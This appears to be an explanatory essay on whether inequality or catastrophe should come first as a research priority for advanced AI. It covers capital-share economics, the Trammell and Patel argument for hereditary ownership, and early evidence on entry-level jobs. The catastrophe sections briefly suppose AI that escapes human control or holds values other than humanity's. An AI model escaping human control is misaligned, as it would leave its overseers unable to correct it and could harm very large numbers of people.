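# Inequality and catastrophe as research priorities for advanced AI

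## What are the two concerns, and why are they compared?

General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks, as today's leading models do. People who study its dangers worry about two broad kinds of harm. It could cause a catastrophe, or the gains and power it brings could be distributed so unequally that social ranks become fixed.

A catastrophe could begin with two nuclear powers relying on AI systems for much of their military planning. In a crisis, the systems on each side could react to each other faster than any officer can follow, and millions of people could die in a war that neither government meant to start. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) lists inadvertent war of this kind among the sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

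The other outcome involves no disaster. Machines do all the work that people are now paid for, and the world is far richer than today. Nearly every company, data centre and robot belongs to the descendants of people who invested in AI early. Everyone else lives on what those owners or the state hand out. Talented people can't earn their way into the owning class, because nobody pays for human talent any more. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that something close to this will follow full automation unless governments agree on a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or the rich become unprecedentedly generous. They argue that the eventual owners will be the people who are wealthiest when the change comes, or their heirs, and among them the ones who save most and invest for the long run.

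### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins very large numbers of people, though authors set different thresholds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. The war described above would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered. Dafoe includes both kinds of existential catastrophe when he writes that superhuman AI with the wrong values could bring about "human extinction or other permanent loss in value". A permanent loss need not involve any deaths, so a world of hereditary owners might qualify.

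Distributional harm lies in who gets the benefits, burdens and power that AI brings, rather than in their total. It can grow even as a country's output doubles.

Inequality is how widely income, wealth, access or power is spread among people at a given time. Stratification is inequality that has hardened into lasting ranks, so that birth or early ownership fixes a person's place. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything), and it gives no information about stratification. The labour economist Gary Fields (2009), in *Does Income Mobility Equalize Longer-term Incomes?*, shows why with an economy of two people. Call them Ann and Ben. In the first year Ann earns 1 and Ben earns 3. In the second year one of them earns 1 and the other earns 5, and everything turns on which. For two people the Gini coefficient is the gap between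 their incomes divided by twice the sum, which gives these figures:

| | Year 1 (Ann, Ben) | Year 2 (Ann, Ben) | Gini, year 1 | Gini, year 2 | Two-year average (Ann, Ben) | Gini of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid society | 1, 3 | 1, 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1, 4 | 0.30 |
| Mobile society | 1, 3 | 5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 3, 2 | 0.10 |

Measuring each year separately shows no difference between the two societies, but over both years the rigid one is three times as unequal. With only two people the coefficient cannot go above 0.5, so 0.30 is large. If the years represent generations, and Ann and Ben represent families, the rigid society is stratified because Ann's children inherit her place.

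Real economies differ in the same way. By Fields's measure, earnings mobility made the longer-term earnings of American men more equal in the 1970s but not in the 1980s or 1990s. In France it did so throughout.

Equal chances can still produce lasting inequality. Fields imagines a group of people with identical incomes who pool their money in a fair lottery with a single winner. Everyone has the same chance of winning, but the outcome is as unequal as possible. If the winner's children inherit the fortune and the lottery is never repeated, a fair start has produced a stratified society. Early stakes in AI companies could work like that lottery.

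In practice, inequality and stratification tend to occur together. In 2012, the economist Alan Krueger coined the term "Great Gatsby curve" for the idea that greater inequality in one generation makes having rich or poor parents matter more in the next.

### What can be unequal, and where

Income is what a person receives in a year, and wealth is what a person owns. Wealth is much more concentrated. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. But concentrated ownership does not by itself make incomes unequal. In their example, two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which has little effect on the national distribution of income because so little income comes from carrots. Concentrated ownership of AI and robots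 would affect income inequality in proportion to the share of all income that comes from them.

Access means who can use capable AI systems, and on what terms. Power means control over decisions that affect other people. Power can become more unequal while incomes stay the same. Dafoe points out that a dictator with autonomous weapons could repress a population without the consent of military officers, who have historically been one check on rulers. Wider access could make power more equal. Dafoe suggests that personal AI advisers might let ordinary citizens take part in politics more easily and with better information, but expects systems that good to come relatively late.

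Each of these can be unequal within a country or between countries, and one kind of inequality can fall while the other rises. Trammell and Patel note that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because they could import equipment and techniques that made their underused workers more productive. Meanwhile, the United States has become more unequal internally. Full automation would stop poor countries from catching up in this way, because it relied on their abundant labour. Dafoe raises a related worry that a few AI firms could capture most of the value worldwide while countries compete to tax them lightly. A remedy for inequality within a country may not reduce inequality between countries. For example, an American tax on AI profits that paid a dividend to Americans would narrow the gap within the United States without helping people in Bangladesh.

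### How the comparison arose

Early plans for AI research treated economic effects and safety as parts of one programme. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, called for research on making AI reliable and good for society as well as more capable. More than 8,000 people signed it early on, including Stephen Hawking, the founders of DeepMind and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The physicist Max Tegmark circulated the letter, hoping to find common ground between people who feared superintelligent AI and people who thought such fears were harming the field's reputation.

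*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out at length the list of topics that went with the letter. The list starts with economics, including when and in what order machines will take over various jobs, and whether automation will push incomes towards a power law, a distribution in which a handful of people receive a very large part of the total. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought the resulting gaps might fall along lines of race, class and gender. They also wanted studies of basic income, and better measures than GDP per head for an automated economy. Law and ethics come next, followed by technical work on verifying AI systems, securing them and keeping them under human control.

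All of that falls under short-term priorities. Under long-term priorities, Russell and colleagues put systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They defended early work on such systems by analogy with home insurance. A household pays for cover even if it doesn't think a fire is likely, and in the same way a merely non-negligible chance can justify a modest investment. Technical safety work appears under both headings, but inequality appears only under the short-term one.

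Dafoe's 2018 agenda also covers both concerns. The abstract names labour displacement and inequality alongside totalitarianism and strategic instability. In the preface, Dafoe restricts the agenda to extreme risks but adds that the most important risks are not necessarily the extreme ones. He then lists four sources of catastrophe: entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and competition so fierce that everyone must give up what they care about to keep pace. Inequality is not on this list. It appears mainly as a cause, because the distribution of wealth helps to determine whether governments stay democratic, and the character of governments affects how the world handles advanced AI. The subsection on that link is two sentences long and recommends a review of the existing literature.

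Dafoe also considers such questions of domestic politics less relevant if AI as capable as people arrives within ten years. That is reasonable when the concern is how inequality influences the way countries build AI, since slow political trends would have little effect by then. It is much less convincing when the concern is inequality caused by AI, because a fast transition leaves less time to spread ownership beforehand.

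The two concerns separated publicly on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center added that it was crucial to address harms people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. Neither the statement nor the press release mentions inequality.

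Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded immediately with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that other risks from AI were as important and far more urgent. Existing systems were "sure to exacerbate inequality", they wrote, and governments could act on that without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They doubted that a society unwilling to deal with present risks would manage future ones. They also argued that the greatest dangers in the history of technology have come from people who use it to accumulate wealth and power, and objected that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to do this, especially by shaping the rules against rogue AI.

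The argument from urgency depends on how soon advanced AI is expected. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. By the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel were writing that, if forecasters and AI developers were right, the automation of all work was probably coming soon. A shorter forecast makes both catastrophe and extreme inequality more urgent, since the same machines could cause both. The objection about wealth and power does not depend on dates, so it applies as much now as it did in 2023.

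Other critics questioned the category of existential risk. Fast Company Middle East quoted Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, as writing that if AI threatens humanity, it does so partly "by accelerating existing trends of wealth and income inequality". The computer scientist Deborah Raji, in remarks to Vice, asked why a problem should have to be an existential risk to matter. Calo counts inequality among the threats to humanity, whereas on Raji's view it would deserve attention even if it were not one.

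The two concerns had appeared together again by March 2026 in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which about 900 individuals signed, from Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also want people to share broadly in the prosperity from AI, and they oppose "lock-in", a social arrangement so stable that later generations cannot change it. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, endorsed the spirit of the principles and added that work must be central to any AI policy. Although signatories can ask for all of this at once, people who fund or do research have to decide which goals to put first.

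### Near-term and long-term

Much of the dispute has been framed in terms of "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, meaning inequality and catastrophe respectively. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these words combine four separate choices, each a matter of degree. A researcher can study today's AI or much more advanced AI (capabilities), study immediate effects or effects far in the future (impacts), prioritize well-understood problems or speculative ones (certainty), and prioritize very large harms or consider harms of every size (extremity).

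Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion with a dispute from 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter, used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and that it was therefore no threat to humanity. Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute as a disagreement about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk at the time, which an argument about dates could not settle.

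Both inequality and catastrophe spread out along these scales:

| Dimension | Inequality | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | From present systems to machines that do all paid work | From human misuse of present systems to AI that escapes human control |
| Impacts | From this year's wages to the rank of people not yet born | From sudden deaths to the loss of all later generations |
| Certainty | Present gaps are open to measurement; permanence is a forecast | Largely a forecast, since nothing comparable has happened |
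| Extremity | From modest pay gaps to near-total concentration of ownership | Very large by definition, and largest for extinction |

Concern about inequality covers such different claims that it is easy to argue for badly. Lazar and colleagues emphasize their certainty that AI will make inequality worse. Trammell and Patel emphasize how extreme it could become, describing a distant future in which a few families own almost everything. Evidence that AI widens some pay gaps today is weak evidence that ownership will be hereditary in a century, and the bleakness of that future is no reason to think present gaps are severe. Combining the certainty of the first claim with the stakes of the second makes the case for inequality look stronger than either claim supports. The same problem arises with catastrophe, where proof that people misuse current systems does not establish that a later system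 will kill everyone.

Near-term and long-term concerns about inequality are still connected. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. They warn that researchers may neglect such questions because they involve both present technology and distant effects, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes them well. Dafoe made a similar connection in a talk at Stanford in January 2018. The abstract, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), lists extreme inequality among the challenges from AI that already existed or soon would.

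An immediate loss could become a lasting one. Suppose a firm replaces its junior staff with AI this year. The workers lose their wages, and some sell their shares to pay the rent. The buyers still hold those shares when machines do nearly all the work, so a bad year has helped decide, possibly for good, which families own assets. Trammell and Patel argue that the distribution of wealth at the moment of transition is the starting point for everything afterwards, so today's inequality should interest even someone who cares only about the far future.

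Some of the disagreement would remain even if forecasts were perfect. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that a person who believes society should help its worst-off members first has a reason to study AI and social justice, however the certainty of harms is weighed against their extremity. Someone who gives great weight to people not yet born may reach a different conclusion. Such differences partly explain the division between AI ethics, a research community known mainly for work on injustice and present harms, and AI safety, known mainly for work on severe future risks. Choosing between inequality and catastrophe, or declining to choose, therefore requires judging how serious each concern is, what research each one needs, and whether the same people and programmes should study both.

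## How could general-purpose AI make inequality large and permanent?

The capital share is the part of a country's income that goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings and software, rather than to people for their work. Trammell and Patel put it at 20 to 40 percent in rich countries historically, so most income went to wages, and a family with no assets could live on them. If AI pushed the capital share far above that range, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth. Families without assets would have little income to save from, and the existing owners could remain the richest permanently.

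### Machines that need workers and machines that don't

Suppose a workshop has ten carpenters. The first ten hammers are very useful, but the hundredth is almost worthless because every carpenter already has one. As the number of hammers grows, their owner has to charge less for each one, and the carpenters can charge more for their time. But if robots can do carpentry by themselves, the hundredth robot can build as much as the first.

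Economists often describe both cases with one formula for output:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital (between 0 and 1), and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). It measures how strongly firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10 percent compared with the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. In a competitive market, where capital and labour each earn what an extra unit adds to output, the capital share is:

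aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Let a be 0.35, and choose units so that capital per worker starts at 1. The capital share is then 35 percent. Now multiply capital per worker by 100 and keep the technology the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and 100 to the power −1 is 0.01. The capital share falls to 0.0035/(0.0035 + 0.65), or about 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and 100 to the power 0.5 is 10. The capital share rises to 3.5/(3.5 + 0.65), or about 84 percent. The same formula gives output and wages as multiples of their starting levels:

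| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 35% | 5.0 times | 5.0 times |
| 2 | 84% | 17.2 times | 4.2 times |
| Infinite | 98% | 35.7 times | Unchanged |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners' total income falls by 98 percent, even though they have a hundred times as much capital as before. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own the oases in a desert and dig new ones until the desert is a swamp and water is nearly free. At an elasticity of 2, the owners' income grows more than fortyfold. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, where the capital share does not change.

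### Why fortunes have not already swallowed everything

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. The rich save more, and they earn better returns because they can afford better managers and more kinds of investment. Piketty found, for example, that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

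For the rich's accumulation of capital to make incomes ever more unequal, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has to be above 1. Below that, returns fall so much as capital accumulates that capital's share of income shrinks. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because the elasticity has been low. The capital share has stayed roughly steady for centuries, which would be a coincidence if capital could easily replace labour. If production needs both, spending on them should rise together, as spending on left and right shoes does. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares.

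The history of invention supports them too. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be ten times as valuable as making the workers 1 percent more efficient. If machines could have replaced workers in this way, growth should also have accelerated, since better machines would have built more machines faster, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate.

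Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity came from Britain and France. In the mid-twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share fell, whereas a low elasticity would have made it rise. Trammell and Patel answer that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share had moved in opposite directions.

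More recent estimates are also below 1. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialized countries combined. At 0.92, the hundredfold increase in the example would lower the capital share from 35 to about 27 percent. The estimate for the eleven countries is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity slightly above 1.

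All this evidence comes from economies in which production still requires people at some stage. In an interview that Patel published in June 2026, Trammell pointed out that capital receives only about half the value of American computers and electronics once you count wages throughout the supply chain. An assembly line may have no workers on it, but people still design its machines and mine the metal for them. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work in such an economy, perhaps for high wages, but production would not require them, so the old estimates of the elasticity are weak evidence about it.

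### How far could the capital share rise?

Trammell and Patel expect the robot owners' share of income to "rise to 1", which would leave labour with practically nothing. This is a much stronger claim than saying that capital's share will rise. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, finds a rise to even 70 or 80 percent plausible, but thinks the share would reach 100 percent only under extreme conditions.

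One such condition is perfect substitution, where humans have no advantage in any task. Wages would then reach zero only if the cost of the equivalent machine did, because a worker can always charge as much as the machine costs. Albrecht's conclusion that labour would be worthless therefore does not quite follow. In the bottom row of the table, the wage stays where it started, but labour's share of income still shrinks towards nothing because the machines produce so much more.

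The other condition is that capital keeps accumulating forever. Investors add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5 percent a year. Depreciation could be about 30 percent a year for advanced AI hardware, mostly because next year's model makes this year's less valuable. With depreciation at 30 percent and the reward for waiting at 3 percent, capital must earn 33 percent a year, however much of it already exists. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops and workers keep part of the national income. Albrecht argues that the rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes AI equipment obsolete sooner.

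An elasticity above 1 isn't enough to clear this hurdle. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on each unit of capital falls towards a floor of 35 percent of its starting level as capital accumulates. If the return before depreciation starts at 12 percent a year, the floor is about 4 percent, which would not cover even the 5 to 10 percent depreciation that economists used to assume for ordinary equipment. To raise the floor to 33 percent, technology would have to make capital about eight times as productive. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent once robot factories can build more robot factories, so they presumably expect such an improvement, though nobody can measure the resulting return yet.

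Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital*, a January 2026 review of the debate, that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has done so completely. That is a fair defence of the claim about complete replacement, but Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before it. A better reply to the point about obsolescence is that if equipment loses value because newer equipment is better, each dollar of new investment also buys more capability. Investors could hold a constant dollar value of machines while those machines did more and more of the work.

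### Will people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that human work will lose its value. His *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026) gives the example of farming, which employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later. Food became far cheaper, and people moved into factory and office jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He also thinks people value some things because a human provides them. A podcast is interesting partly because a particular person is talking, and plentiful AI art could make human art more desirable.

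Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described to Patel an experiment that provides some evidence for this. People offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. A job could survive for the same reason. For example, a doctor might leave the insurance forms to AI while patients kept paying to hear a diagnosis from a person.

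An art print is close to the best case for human work, yet the extra amount people would pay for a human-made print shrank once the artist made many copies. Imas acknowledges that economists lack data on this premium for most goods and services. The farming example is also less reassuring than it seems, because the workers who left farms moved into tasks that machines could not do. Full automation would leave only the tasks where customers specifically want a person.

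Even if people have a strong taste for human services, labour might still receive a small share of income. Suppose human services make up 40 percent of consumption, but only 30 percent of output goes to consumption and the rest goes to building machines. If robots do all the investment work, labour receives 12 percent of national income. The people who own the most may also have little appetite for human services. Trammell argued to Patel that someone who never tires of what machines can provide will save more than someone who is easily satisfied, and will hold most of the wealth in the long run. Most spending will then go to what machines provide.

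The share of spending that goes to human services also depends on whether people keep inventing new products. Trammell imagines someone in medieval Mongolia who foresees automation and concludes that people will soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this to continue, though he thinks it could go either way. Computing is an example of the other outcome. The number of transistors has grown enormously, but their price has fallen so fast that computing takes a shrinking share of the economy. If people similarly ran out of uses for robots, spending on human services could become a larger share of the economy.

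### Wages can rise while labour's share falls

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. In the example with an elasticity of 2, labour's share drops from 65 to 16 percent, but the wage quadruples because output per worker grows seventeenfold.

Autor and Kausik show how automation can raise the average wage while reducing labour's share of output. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so it rises if automation raises output per hour proportionally more than it lowers the labour share. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling capital and labour doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual share was above this level in all twelve countries they studied. By their calculation, the falling labour share produced about 16 percent of American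 real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The 16 percent figure is fragile because it depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, with an elasticity of 1 and constant productivity, a lower labour share raises wages only if the labour share times the natural logarithm of capital per hour is greater than 1. With a labour share of 0.6 and capital of 200 dollars per hour, this product is about 3.2. If the same capital is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, the product is negative, and the formula implies that a lower labour share reduces wages. Wages can still rise while the labour share falls, as in the earlier example, where the wage rises because each worker has more capital.

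Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete. They expect wages to fall if companies use market power to cut labour's share. They accept that a lower labour share makes incomes more unequal, because few people own much capital. If a worker's pay quadruples while the owners' income grows fortyfold, the worker is better off but much further behind the owners.

Automation could also leave households worse off in absolute terms. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy of high-skilled and low-skilled workers who save in case they lose their position. In one scenario, automation replaces much low-skilled work, makes it harder to move into skilled work, speeds up obsolescence and enriches a narrow group of owners. Consumption and the capital stock both end up lower than they would have been without automation. Both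 end up higher in a scenario with larger productivity gains, slower obsolescence and broader ownership. Using rough indicators, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios, and treats the bad one as a stress test rather than a central estimate. Obsolescence slows capital accumulation in this model, as Albrecht suggests, but this doesn't protect workers.

### Who would own the capital

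Even if the capital share stops well short of 100 percent, incomes could become more unequal than in any country today. Take the case most favourable to equality, in which everyone earns the same wage. The Gini coefficient of income is then the capital share multiplied by the Gini coefficient of capital income. Besides the 0.75 for American wealth as a whole, Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 for shares in public companies. If capital income followed one or the other of these patterns, the results would be:

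| Capital share | Income Gini if capital income follows wealth | Income Gini if capital income follows share ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 84% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The actual American figure of 0.42 is higher than the top row because wages are unequal too. The highest recorded figure Trammell and Patel find for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Before taxes and transfers, Albrecht's intermediate outcome of 70 or 80 percent could therefore match or exceed that record. His objection counts against labour income disappearing completely, but much less against extreme inequality.

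Trammell and Patel expect share ownership to be the better guide to future inequality, because companies would gain the most from automation. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1 percent. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. The land under it isn't worth much for those uses either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

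Private companies are even harder for ordinary savers to invest in. Their share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They attribute this mainly to the growing value of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to price and companies can't explain publicly without revealing valuable information. If a few people eventually owned nearly everything, companies would also have little reason to go public to raise money from everyone else.

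Trammell has since sounded less worried about this. He told Patel in June 2026 that private firms still made up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He said OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and AI could make the paperwork of a listing easier. Anyone who owned an index fund, which holds shares in many companies, would then get part of the gains. This does not help the 42 percent of Americans who held no shares as of 2022.

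As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest the income Gini might settle at 0.95 after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. They think the rich will save at higher rates and earn higher returns, in which case inequality would keep growing.

### What compounding does

Suppose two families each start with a million dollars, and one fortune grows at 6 percent a year while the other grows at 4 percent. After a century the families have about 339 million and 50 million dollars, so the first is almost seven times as rich. This can happen without any difference in skill or luck if both earn 8 percent but the first reinvests three quarters of its returns and the second reinvests half. At a return of 30 percent, which is possible in a very fast-growing economy, the same reinvestment rates would make the first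 family almost seven times as rich in about 30 years.

Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to bet to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who invest roughly this way eventually own almost everything. More cautious investors' wealth grows too slowly to keep up, and more reckless investors go bust. If the rich also have access to better investments, the winners will be among those who started out richest.

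*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests how strongly unequal returns concentrate wealth. In the simulation, households' returns typically differ by about five percentage points, and a household that does well one year tends to do well the next. Without government intervention, the Gini coefficient of wealth settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1 percent hold about 24 percent of all wealth. Wealth taxes lower the simulated Gini coefficient to about 0.15, though economists dispute how well such taxes would work in practice.

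The figure of 0.63 is below today's American figure, so it isn't a forecast for an automated America. Inequality settles at that level in Wossnig's model because a few households die each year and newcomers with little wealth replace them, which keeps breaking up the largest fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of turnover to weaken.

### How rank becomes hereditary

The mechanism described so far produces large gaps, but stratification also requires that people can no longer change places. Today, someone with no assets can rise by earning a good wage and investing part of it. Once capital income is far larger than wages, an exceptional engineer or surgeon can't save enough to catch up with an ordinary heir, even if wages are higher than they are now.

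New companies are the other main way for people to become rich. Their founders and early employees own large stakes in businesses that grow by taking customers from older firms, so some of the next generation's biggest fortunes go to people who were not already the biggest investors. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems are the entrepreneurs, because the founder's stake would then go to the AI's owner.

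A child's economic position would then depend on inheritance, which is determined by how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. The education, connections and talents that parents also pass on would lose their economic value. Today, much saving is done by young people who invest part of their wages and spend the money in retirement. Meanwhile, the equipment they have paid for raises the wages of the next generation. That would stop once equipment no longer made workers more valuable. People might then not inherit until old age, unless parents began to hand over their wealth much earlier.

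In the past, heirs often lost the family fortune. Patel suggests that the Rockefellers don't own everything partly because, before index funds, there was no easy way to invest in the whole economy, and anyone who missed the few companies responsible for most of its growth fell behind. AI advisers would prevent many investing mistakes. Heirs could still overspend, but a family that spent its capital could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect parents to restrict what their heirs can spend. Family trusts already let parents leave money that descendants have no right to spend quickly, and AI trustees might be better at following such instructions. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law makes them spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher.

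Imas is less sure that the rich will behave like this. He told Patel that great industrialists have usually wanted admiration as well as money, and have built libraries and bought a lot of things. Patel answered that a few exceptions would be enough, because a fortune that is continually reinvested will eventually outgrow all those that are spent. The arithmetic is correct, but the fortune would have to go a long time without war, confiscation or heirs who stop reinvesting. Longer lives would make this easier, since the person who wanted the fortune to grow could keep managing it.

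### Rich and poor countries

AI could also entrench inequality between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that it could reverse the gains developing countries have made over half a century from joining the world economy. They argue that the new technologies reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many poor countries sell, and tend to create markets in which the winner takes nearly everything. The winners are likely to be in rich countries.

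Trammell and Patel build on this argument. They expect that once full automation ends the catch-up growth that relied on abundant labour, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to its initial capital per person. Oil has already attracted American data centres to the Gulf states, but few other countries can attract them this way. Natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own a large share of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

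A country that imports its AI could also lose ownership of its economy. In Wossnig's simulation, the foreign owner of the AI collects a licence fee worth about an eighth of the country's output and gradually buys up local capital, until foreigners own about 70 percent of it. If the fee rises as AI takes over more work, they end up with almost all of it. Wossnig has Britain and the European Union in mind, so this is a problem for rich countries too.

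More hopeful outcomes are possible. Imas told Patel that if freely available AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, companies everywhere will be able to use them, and the profits will spread as they did with electricity. He also mentioned that mobile banking is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany because Nigerians skipped an older system. Trammell advises poor countries to start buying shares in the world's AI supply chain now, through a national fund or subsidies to citizens, and to train people to use AI. But the countries that most need such a fund have the least money to put in it. They are also more vulnerable to a long period in which AI can replace their exports but investment returns are still too low for small savings to support many people.

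### Would today's property rights survive?

All these forecasts depend on ownership meaning what it does now. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains under human control and 2025 property law. He thinks a loss of control is more realistic. If people did keep control, he would expect ideas about property to change as goods became abundant, and he asks why anyone would need to own robots once every material want was satisfied.

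Abundance would not reach everyone automatically. Zvi points out that a person with no capital and no saleable labour can't buy even very cheap goods, and would need public transfers or charity. In such a rich world, a tiny tax would pay for a comfortable life for everyone, though the same people would still be the richest. Zvi would be content with that even if other people owned galaxies, provided the political system was stable, but he worries that great wealth tends to become political power.

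Zvi thinks Thompson is right about property. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but lists several they leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that everyone respects property claims of any size indefinitely. If AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it, and differences of wealth among humans would matter much less. This makes a future of hereditary human owners less likely, but it doesn't improve the chances of an equal one. AI could also make existing property claims harder to overturn. Trammell and Patel share Dafoe's worry about rulers with autonomous weapons, and those weapons could also protect a distribution of property that most people wanted to change.

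## What has AI done to inequality so far?

By late 2026, the clearest change that AI might have caused was a shortage of entry-level office jobs for young people. Total employment had held up, and most studies found little effect on pay. Economists know much less about AI's effect on wealth, where the main figures come from a model, or on the gap between rich and poor countries.

### First jobs in the United States

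*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The records are detailed enough to follow young workers month by month. The paper tracks a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could automate a job's tasks, and splits them into five groups.

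From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay in exposed jobs did not fall behind pay in other jobs.

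Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as early signs and don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. Their own checks support this caution. Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap halves to 9 points when they adjust for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, the gap is 8 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the divergence is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records.

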